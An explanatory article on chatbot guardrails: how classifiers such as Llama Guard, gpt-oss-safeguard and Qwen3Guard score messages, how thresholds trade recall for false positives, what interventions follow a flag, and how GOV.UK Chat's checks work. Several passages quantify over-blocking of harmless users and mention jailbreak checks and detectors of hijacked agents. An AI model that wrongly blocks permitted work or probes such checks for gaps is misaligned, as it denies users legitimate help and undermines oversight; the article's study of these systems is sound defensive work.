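# How chatbot guardrails check messages and interrupt conversations

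## The checks around a chatbot and what a flag can trigger

A chatbot guardrail is an automatic check that sits outside the language model writing the answers and can block, replace or stop a message. Companies use guardrails to enforce a policy, meaning their written rules on which content they allow and which counts as a violation. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude chatbot, prohibits creating malware, designing weapons and running networks of fake accounts, among other things. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses the term "guardrail" for lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, a second language model acting as judge and, where a model runs code or uses tools, a monitor that can stop the run.

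Developers also try to make the model itself safe before release, by training it on examples of harmless behaviour and on people's preferences between answers. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes guardrails as a further layer of protection, because that training does not always prevent harmful answers. Unlike the training, which happens once, a guardrail runs every time somebody sends a message.

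### The path of a message

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual sequence of checks in Amazon's cloud service, which other companies use to build chatbots. An input check first compares the user's message with every rule the company has switched on, running the comparisons in parallel to save time. If any comparison finds a breach, the system discards the model's work on the question and sends the user a text the company wrote in advance. Otherwise, an output check examines the model's answer and can pass it unchanged, replace it with a prewritten text, or mask only the sensitive details.

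An intervention message is the text a user sees in place of an answer, or after an answer that was cut off. It is often terse. According to IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, the company's tool for trying out models shows "The input was rejected as inappropriate" when it blocks a question and "Potentially harmful text removed" when it blocks an answer.

Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how a similar product from the network company Cloudflare blocks a message. The user asks how to steal company data without detection. Cloudflare's gateway, which sits between the application and the model, sends the question to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which marks it as unsafe under "Non-Violent Crimes". The operator has set that category to block, so the question never reaches the application's OpenAI model, and the user sees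 "Prompt blocked due to security configurations".

On Amazon's service, if the input check blocks a question, the operator pays only for that check. If the output check blocks an answer, the operator pays for both checks and for generating the answer, even though the user never sees it.

The check can also fail to run. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small guardrail model for Russian and English, distinguishes "fail-open" systems, which let all traffic through while the guardrail is down, from "fail-closed" systems, which block all of it. A company running a homework helper for children could reasonably choose differently from one running an internal coding tool.

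### Scores, thresholds and flags

Most of the commercial checks rely on classifiers, which are models that read text and score how likely it is to break the policy. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category, not that the text is more severe. The filter for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, instead grades the severity of hate, sex, violence and self-harm in text as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of violent-sounding text that belongs in the safe class.

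The system treats a message as a violation when its score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a message scoring 0.83 gets a flag and one scoring 0.79 passes. Lowering the threshold increases the share of real violations the classifier catches (its recall), but it also flags more harmless messages (false positives). Operators tend to fix the false-positive rate first. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) points out that guardrails in production run at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking ordinary traffic, so the useful measure of a classifier is its recall at that rate. OpenAI warns developers who apply their own thresholds to its scores that they may need to recalibrate them when it upgrades the underlying model.

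Better classifiers reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every biology question, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%. The company still keeps a safety margin, which means the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

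*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives a mathematical reason to expect some error to remain. It proves that, if a model can output any string, an exact guardrail exists only when the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly tell whether any given string is forbidden. Idealised rules that judge text by whether it is true, or code by what it does when it runs, are not decidable. For such rules, any guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem gives no error rate for real traffic, and the paper says guardrails can still be effective.

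A flag means that the classifier has labelled a message or answer as breaking the policy. How to respond to the flag is a separate decision. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals rather than automatic blocks, and Cloudflare lets the operator choose for each category whether to ignore a finding, record it or block the message. Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" by the user.

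### Refusals and format errors

A refusal can look exactly like a block to the user, but a block comes from an outside check, while a refusal comes from the chatbot's own model, which learned in training to decline certain requests. A refusal can therefore appear even when no outside check has fired. One developer switched off Azure's content filters and kept receiving "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the likely cause was the model's own behaviour and not the filter. Changing a trained model's behaviour is harder than changing a guardrail's settings, which an operator can do in a minute.

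A third possibility is that the software rejects a request because it is malformed or too long, which has nothing to do with policy. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates the three cases for developers. A request that fails validation returns an error code. When the model itself declines, the developer receives ordinary text. When a classifier steps in, the answer breaks off with the stop reason "refusal", which is confusing because the model has not refused anything. The interrupted answer still counts as a successful response, so a developer who checks only for errors will miss it.

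Other companies distinguish less clearly between content moderation and other errors. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the Chinese chatbot maker DeepSeek often answers sensitive requests with the error "Content Exists Risk", which it classifies as an invalid request error even when the request is correctly formatted. The opposite confusion arose in the study's first round of data on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where 103 of 166 apparent refusals were actually about length. Counting all 166 as content moderation would have more than doubled the true figure.

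### Why systems check both the question and the answer

Microsoft's *Content streaming* gives an example of a harmless-looking question whose answer breaks the rules. A user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The input check rates the request safe for hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and the model starts to write out the song. A filter for protected material then detects the lyrics and stops the answer. No input check could have found the lyrics, because the request did not contain them. The harm here is to a copyright holder, but the same thing can happen with any other prohibited material that the model can produce and the question does not spell out.

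Conversely, an alarming question can have a harmless answer. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for live services, gives the example of a user who asks whether Article 105 of the criminal code makes it a crime to post radical slogans on foreign platforms. A classifier that reacts to "radical slogans" and "crime" will flag the question, even though the answer is a short explanation of a statute.

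Input checks are useful even though the answer is what does the damage. They stop plainly forbidden requests before the operator pays for a reply, and they give the system another chance to catch what the output check misses. Output checks also make mistakes. For example, OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Some answers, such as "Yes, the second one", can't be judged without the question, so an exchange classifier judges the answer together with the user's message.

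### What can follow a flag

The mildest response steers the model's reply without stopping the conversation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware, Anthropic can add to the standing instructions that the model reads before it answers. The other interventions follow, roughly from least to most severe for the user.

1. The system blocks the message before the model's answer begins, as in Cloudflare's example. The user loses an answer but can usually rephrase and try again.

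2. The system replaces a finished answer with a fixed text. The user has waited for the whole reply and sees none of it.

3. The system cuts the answer off while the model is still writing. This takes a streaming check, which runs during the writing, and it leaves the user with a fragment.

4. The system retracts text that the user has already seen. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek's app starting to type out an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleting it and calling the subject "beyond my current scope". The German broadcaster DW watched an answer about Taiwan vanish within seconds in the same way. Azure has an optional mode that makes retraction necessary: the text appears at once, the filter's verdict can come up to about 1,000 characters late, and Microsoft advises developers to remove what the user should not have seen.

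5. The system passes the request to a fallback model, a less capable one that takes over after a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how some cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5 go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and gets an answer, but the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the chat unless the user switches back.

6. The system pauses the chat. This is what happens in the same product when the user has turned automatic switching off. The conversation waits until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model.

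7. The system ends the chat, and the user has to start a new one. Developers who build on Claude face something close to this after a classifier stops an answer. They must remove or rewrite the message that caused the stop, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue.

8. The company suspends or closes the account. This usually rests on more than one flag. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff may review flagged content, the company takes severity and past violations into account, and users can appeal.

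The order is only approximate. A user in the middle of a long task may prefer a paused chat to a silent switch to a weaker model, though Anthropic says it labels every switched answer. The first seven interventions affect one conversation, so a mistake wastes some of the user's time. Suspension, the last item, takes away every conversation at once, which gives a company good reason to require stronger evidence than a single score.

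### How many flags are wrong

How strongly a single flag suggests a violation depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 messages are violations. A classifier with a recall of 95% would flag 950 of them and miss 50. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless message in 200, it would also flag 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless messages.

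| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate, the share of all traffic that gets flagged, is about 0.6%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 950 out of 5,945, or about 16%. The remaining flags fall on people who did nothing wrong.

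In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are violations, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in a thousand, raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 16% to about 17%. Reducing false positives helps much more. For half of all flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a fifth of its starting value. Precision also rises when violations make up more of the traffic. If one message in a hundred were a violation, about 66% of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

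A false-positive rate of 0.5% is an optimistic assumption for text. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new guardrail on harmless real-world traffic, and they stopped an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of text queries and 2.32% to 2.80% of answers. The rates were far lower for traffic that included images, at 0.11% to 0.60% of queries. With the text-query rates and the same 95% recall, only about 2% of the flags on users' messages in the example would be correct.

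Detectors that look for AI agents an attacker has turned against their owner can also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that ranks a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of traffic and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1%, its precision, the share of alerts that were true, fell to 0.4%. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% when all the non-attacks were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

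A classifier is still useful despite these limits. The one in the worked example finds 95% of the violations and leaves more than 99% of the traffic unflagged. But the limits make a flag alone poor grounds for closing an account, even though it is decent grounds for withholding one answer.

### Errors over a whole conversation

Small error rates add up over a conversation. If each harmless message has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, the chance that all 20 user messages in a chat pass is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. The guardrail would then interrupt about 9.5% of harmless 20-message chats. If it also checks the 20 answers with the same error rate, the figure rises to about 18%. At *PGuard*'s lowest average false-flag rate for text queries, 3.69%, checking the user messages alone would interrupt more than half of such chats.

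Errors are often related, although the calculation assumes that a false flag on one message doesn't change the chance of a false flag on the next. Some errors cluster around topics. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that an off-the-shelf classifier wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless legal questions with alarming keywords, or 35.71%. A law student revising criminal law will ask many such questions in a row. Errors can also be tied to a fixed phrase. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer complains that a French instruction was blocked as "Sexual (medium)". The instruction told the chatbot to ask new users whether they prefer the formal or the informal "you", so the error could recur with every new user.

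Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and earlier messages, so a single sentence can trigger the check again on later turns. Anthropic warns users who switch back to the stronger model that this may happen while the original request is still in the conversation, and says that editing the message often helps.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* also describes more sensitive filters that the company may temporarily apply to people who repeatedly violate its policies. According to the same page, the filters can flag harmless content and miss harmful content, so someone with a few false flags could conceivably be placed under a stricter check, which would then produce more false flags.

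When false flags cluster in certain chats, the total stays the same but fewer users are affected, each more often. A thousand harmless chats of 20 messages each contain 20,000 messages, so a false-flag rate of 0.5% per message produces 100 false flags on average. If the flags fall independently, they affect about 95 chats, nearly all of them only once. If they come in groups of five, they affect only 20 chats, and users such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a virology student see the intervention message repeatedly.

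## Llama Guard: a classifier that reads a written policy

Llama Guard, the classifier that flagged the question about stealing company data in Cloudflare's example, is a language model. Meta retrained Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, to judge whether messages break a policy. The model receives the policy as part of its input at every check, so an operator can change the rules by editing a few paragraphs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Llama Guard* that the moderation services of the time each enforced a fixed policy, and that none treated checking a user's question and checking a chatbot's answer as separate tasks.

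### The prompt and the verdict

For each check, the model receives a prompt with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of categories with a description of what is unsafe in each, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The model writes either "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line. The 2023 policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

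In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should answer "safe" when instructed to judge the user and "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning, when instructed to judge the chatbot. The two instructions differ by only a few words, so the same model can check both inputs and outputs. When it judges an answer, its input also includes the question, which makes it an exchange classifier.

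### From a word to a score

A language model chooses its next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities. The verdict always starts with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as the classifier's score. If *s* is the logit for "safe", *u* is the logit for "unsafe", and every other word is negligible, then

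score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ).

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe". The score is 1.65 / (1.65 + 7.39), or about 0.18, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.15. A threshold of 0.15 flags every message where the logit for "unsafe" is less than about 1.73 below the logit for "safe".

Some software discards the score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper that marks a message as invalid if the word "unsafe" appears in the model's output, and then lists the category codes. This is roughly the same as fixing the threshold at 0.5, so an operator who finds that too many violations get through can't adjust the threshold without changing the code.

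### Training data and first tests

To train the model, Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's models wrote the answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which usually tries to provoke failures in models, then labelled each question and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 pairs, with three quarters used for training and the rest for testing.

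The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. That leaves roughly two dozen self-harm prompts for the test.

The researchers also had to stop the model from memorising the six categories and ignoring the list in its prompt. In some training examples, they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

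About 48% of the prompts in the data broke the policy, far more than in ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.18 does not mean an 18% chance of a violation in live use. If the scores were perfectly calibrated to the training data, and violations and harmless messages looked the same in both settings, a score of 0.18 would mean about a 0.02% chance of a violation in traffic where one message in a thousand breaks the policy.

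The tests compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a Google tool for detecting toxic comments. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, questions | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
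| Meta's test set, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard because their labels follow the policy it was trained on, while the other classifiers were trained on other policies. OpenAI's classifier had the same advantage on OpenAI's own dataset, where it scored slightly higher than Llama Guard. ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots, is the fairest of the four tests because none of the classifiers had trained on it. Llama Guard also scored highest on ToxicChat, but its score was much lower than in the first two rows.

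At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86.4% of the unsafe questions in Meta's test set, and 88.0% of its flags were correct. Given the share of unsafe questions in the set, these figures imply that it also flagged roughly 11% of the safe ones. That rate would be unworkable in a general chatbot, although the test set's safe questions are probably harder to judge than everyday ones.

### Changing the policy text

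Inan and colleagues tested whether rewriting the policy changes Llama Guard's verdicts as intended. They used OpenAI's moderation set, which has 1,680 prompts labeled according to OpenAI's categories. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's six categories in the prompt. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised the score to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, higher than the 0.856 scored by OpenAI's own classifier.

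New rules helped, and examples helped more, but the model did nearly as well with the wrong policy as with the right one. This could be because the two policies mostly agree about what is harmful, or because the model relies more on its training than on the policy it is given. The overall score doesn't show which.

Operators with labelled data can instead train the model further. Llama Guard trained on 20% of ToxicChat's training data matched an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

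### Llama Guard 4: shared categories, images and more languages

The first Llama Guard was trained for its task in English and could judge only text. Later versions addressed both limits and replaced Meta's own categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how the company switched to a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, hoping that other developers would adopt the same standard. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts several images at once. Its 14 categories include defamation, privacy, elections and specialised advice.

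According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe English answers in the company's internal test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. The first rate is four percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and the second is three points lower. In seven other languages, the classifier caught only 43% of unsafe answers on average, slightly less than Llama Guard 3, and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones. Since both rates are lower than in English, part of the problem may be that the model needs a lower threshold for flagging answers in other languages.

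In the previous section's example, where 1,000 messages in a million are violations, the English figures would produce 690 correct flags and 109,890 false ones, so only about one flag in 160 would be right. Real traffic is probably easier to classify than Meta's test, but it would have to be far easier to justify blocking an answer based on these flags without a second check.

An operator can use the classifier to check users' questions or the chatbot's answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking questions prevented more violations but also led to more refusals, because an alarming question can still get a harmless answer.

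### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from the developer's policy

Llama Guard reads a policy, but its training examples all came from one set of rules. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum using the model to find posts about cheating, a category that no standard list of hazards would include. gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

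The model receives the policy and the content together, reasons in writing about how the rules apply, and then gives a verdict. In the version that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The verdict comes last, so an operator can no longer get a score from the first word.

This design makes it much quicker to change a policy. With a conventional classifier, the developer has to relabel thousands of examples and train again, because the classifier learns the rules only from the labels. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy and reads the model's reasoning to find problems in the wording. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy.

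OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, a far more capable general model at the time. Accuracy on individual policies must have been higher, since one wrong verdict made the whole answer incorrect. Still, an operator who gives the model a long rulebook shouldn't expect it to apply every rule correctly.

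OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant material, then passes it to Safety Reasoner, a related internal model. In some launches, safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing power.

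A newer design is meant to apply a custom policy without the wait. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories in a single pass. It is fast enough for live chat, and operators can again adjust thresholds, but it produces no written reasoning for them to inspect.

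### Qwen3Guard's middle category

Even when safety rules are clear, operators may differ in what they tolerate. The operators of a children's app and a crime writers' forum might agree that a message describes a stabbing but want different verdicts. Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, therefore has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe in strict mode or safe in loose mode. Another version checks answers while the chatbot is writing them.

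The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the developers created the middle label, "controversial". Because they had few examples that people had marked as controversial, they used disagreement between classifiers instead. They split their training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the proportion of safe examples to make one stricter than the other. Both classifiers then judged the other half, and the examples on which they disagreed were labeled "controversial". People might not disagree about the same examples.

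The results show that a single boundary causes trouble because test sets differ in how strict their labels are. The report measures accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high. On ToxicChat, which has fairly permissive labels, the medium-sized model scored 0.711 when trained with two labels. When trained with three, it scored 0.809 in loose mode and 0.662 in strict mode. The order reversed on Aegis, a test set with stricter labels, where the model scored 0.753 in loose mode, 0.861 with two labels and 0.909 in strict mode.

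However, the operator has to pick the right mode, and the report's headline figures use whichever mode did better on each test set. The largest model averages 0.900 this way on seven sets of English prompts. With either mode used throughout, its average would be about 0.86, slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older classifier with no such switch. An operator can get closer to 0.900 by first testing both modes on a sample of its own traffic.

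### How the classifiers compare in outside tests

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven existing guardrails in 13 language settings. They drew safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in the original languages and used language models to write questions and answers that break or respect each rule. Some questions are direct, while others hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic wording. The harmless counterparts of these disguised questions mention the same dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose. The table gives the share of violations each classifier caught, followed by the share of harmless items it wrongly flagged.

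| Classifier | Direct questions | Disguised questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than chance on answers, flagging safe ones more often than unsafe ones. gpt-oss-safeguard looks far better throughout, but it had a large advantage because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with every item, while Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard used their own categories. A live service doesn't know in advance which rule a message might break, so it would have to supply the whole policy. gpt-oss-safeguard got 43.6% on that harder task in OpenAI's test.

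Many of the rules are also missing from the usual hazard lists, including duties that apply to companies building AI systems. OpenAI's moderation service caught about 1% of the direct violations, though it did passably on older tests. So the low figures mostly measure how far the built-in policies differ from the regulations. The gaps were smaller on six older multilingual test sets, where average F1 scores were 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.69 for Qwen3Guard and 0.55 for Llama Guard 4. Zhao and colleagues' own competing classifier came first in both comparisons. Human annotators agreed with the language models' labels about 82% of the time.

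Other tests also suggest that Llama Guard 4 flags messages sparingly. In *RealGuard* (2026), it caught 63.6% of harmful requests and 52.5% of harmful answers. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guardrails, found that Llama Guard 4's precision was considerably higher than its recall, while the opposite was true of Google's ShieldGemma models.

Llama Guard's accuracy varies by language even when the policy stays the same. On one set of chatbot answers, the Qwen Team measured an F1 of 0.664 for Llama Guard 4 in English, 0.553 in Spanish and 0.468 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, in strict mode, scored between 0.77 and 0.79 in all three. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 for Spanish but not for Arabic, so the classifier can be less accurate than in English even in a language it officially supports. The Qwen Team was testing a competitor's model, but Meta's own multilingual figures also show weaker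 performance outside English.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the second large comparison, used 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled by hand. A thousand of them came from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies, and the reviewers judged all of these safe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of them when it used its own categories and 4.5% when the researchers put Bluesky's policy in the prompt.

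This effect is much larger than in the 2023 test and shows that a written policy can prevent many false flags. But Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model from which Meta derived Llama Guard 4, flagged only 2.0% of the same posts under the same policy. It also caught 96% of violations among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, compared with 61% for Llama Guard 4. The specialised training seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse at following policies written by others.

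Training a classifier on many policies does not automatically solve this. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a small classifier trained to accept different policies, which the company says outperforms models up to seven times its size. In the Bluesky test, it caught 96% of the violations in a random sample of posts, but it flagged 34% of the sample when only 2.7% of the posts were violations. The test used social media posts, many with images, rather than chatbot conversations. The recall figures from the random sample are rough because it contained only about 27 violations, but the false-flag figures are based on far more posts.

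Much of the disagreement between tests comes from differences in policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that reversed some labels in several test sets because those labels contradicted the policy used for the comparison. The model gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) tested it with one its own team wrote, and the resulting score partly reflects how well that policy was written.

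The Qwen Team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts is an extreme case. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.189, and the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 0.886 in strict mode. Qwen3Guard has a category for false information about government actions, historical events and public figures, but Llama Guard 4 has no equivalent. An operator who doesn't want to police political speech would have little reason to prefer the higher-scoring model.

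### Fiction, news and medical questions

Small differences in a policy's wording can reverse the verdict on difficult material. Llama Guard 4's category for violent crimes covers answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. A murder scene in a detective story normally does none of these and should pass, but a scene in which a character recites working instructions for a bomb still enables a crime. Qwen3Guard's category for violence also includes depictions of it, so the murder scene would break that policy if the classifier applied it literally. On sex, Llama Guard 4 prohibits any answer that contains erotica, with no exception for a romance novel. Qwen3Guard's category is even wider and covers any sexual reference to or description of a person.

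News is difficult for a different reason, which is that some categories depend on facts. Llama Guard 4 counts a statement as defamation only if it is false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. "The minister took bribes" could therefore be safe on the day of a conviction and a violation after a successful appeal. The elections category covers incorrect information about when and where to vote, and whether "the polls close at eight" is correct depends on the place. A classifier that can't look anything up can only estimate whether such statements are true from what it learned in training. Meta acknowledges this and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a lot.

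Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reports that an earlier image-capable version nevertheless scored 0.967 for defamation and 0.957 for elections in an internal test. The test probably contained many obviously false claims. The same version scored only 0.764 for specialised advice.

The specialised advice category is awkward because it covers medical, legal and financial advice whether or not the advice is good. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. The question is harmless, but a correct and useful answer contains medical advice and so breaks the rule. A health service could delete the category from the prompt. The original Llama Guard was trained on shortened lists to allow this. But the category also prohibits telling people that dangerous activities are safe, which a health service would surely want to keep. It would do better to rewrite the rule and then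 test whether the classifier follows the new wording.

Rewriting a policy can change which answers count as violations, as the self-harm rule shows. Under the 2023 policy, when someone expressed an intention to harm themselves, any answer that didn't link to health resources was a violation, even if it was supportive. Llama Guard 4's rule covers only answers that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a kind reply without a link would now pass.

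## GOV.UK Chat: a fixed reply in place of a failed answer

An operator can build a guardrail without a purpose-built safety classifier such as Llama Guard. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, uses an ordinary language model to check its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes each check as another call to the model, with instructions to test text against certain rules.

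The chatbot answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services, using only guidance from the GOV.UK website. GDS added it to the government's phone app in March 2026 without publicity. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

### From question to answer

Someone who has just become self-employed might ask, "How do I apply for a UTR?", meaning a taxpayer's reference number. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives this example and covers the version of the chatbot that GDS tested in late 2025.

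Before any language model reads the question, simple software searches it for personal data. Text with an @ sign in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and 16 digits in a row count as a payment card number. If the software finds an email address, card number or phone number, it rejects the question without storing it and tells the user. The check is quick, but it would presumably reject a harmless 16-digit reference number and miss a medical history written out in words.

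The UTR question passes and goes to the input check, which looks for jailbreaks (attempts to trick the chatbot into producing something inappropriate or revealing its hidden instructions). The model doing the check returns only a pass or a fail.

The system also uses a language model to sort questions by type (GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). For example, "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting, and if a user asks for personal advice, the system suggests what to do instead. GOV.UK Chat can therefore decline to answer a question that has passed the jailbreak check.

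For a genuine question, such as the one about the UTR, GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 official pages, divided into roughly 700,000 passages. It picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question, and the model drafts an answer from them.

The output check then compares the draft with a numbered list of rules, including rules on personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. DSIT says the check also looks at tone, quality and whether the draft gives advice. The checking model returns "False | None" if the draft breaks no rule, or "True" followed by the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4". The user receives the answer only if it passes.

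GDS publishes the program's code but keeps the rules and the instructions to the model private. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons: tests showed that the instructions would significantly help an attacker, and they contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write. Outsiders can see how the software handles a verdict, but not how broadly the rules define "political rhetoric".

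### What the user sees and what GDS keeps

GDS added the output check in 2024, after testers provoked bad answers that the team didn't think it could prevent by rewriting the chatbot's instructions. According to GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team considered making a separate model call for every rule. This would have made it clearer why a draft failed, but would have been slower and more expensive. The team chose a single call covering all the rules, which had done well in early tests and could be ready for the pilot, although a model is more likely to get a long and complex set of instructions wrong.

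The team chose to show everyone the same message, which says that the answer triggered a guardrail, rather than tell users which rule the answer had broken. Users therefore see the same text whether the draft answer contained a phone number or a political opinion, and they don't learn what to change. GDS expected to improve these messages later.

Other companies keep their error messages vague on purpose. Guru's *Setting Up AI Guardrails*, a help page for a workplace chatbot, explains that users see a generic error after a suspected jailbreak so that attackers can't use the message to refine their approach. That is a good reason to say little about a jailbreak check, but a weaker one when the chatbot has put something unsuitable in its answer to an innocent question.

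The user never sees the failed draft, but GDS probably keeps it. DSIT's record states that the system stores questions, answers and details of individual model responses for 12 months, and a rejected draft is a model response. Staff need these drafts to find out whether the check was right to block them. GDS's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) also included plans for a longer-term log of the system's behaviour in case of legal claims.

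### When the checker itself fails

A checker can time out or return something the software can't interpret, such as "True | None", which would mean both that the draft breaks a rule and that it breaks none. The software must then either let the message pass (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

GDS's guide to the guardrails lists the valid verdicts but doesn't specify what happens when the software receives anything else. DSIT says that users receive only answers that have passed, which implies that the system withholds an answer if it gets no valid verdict.

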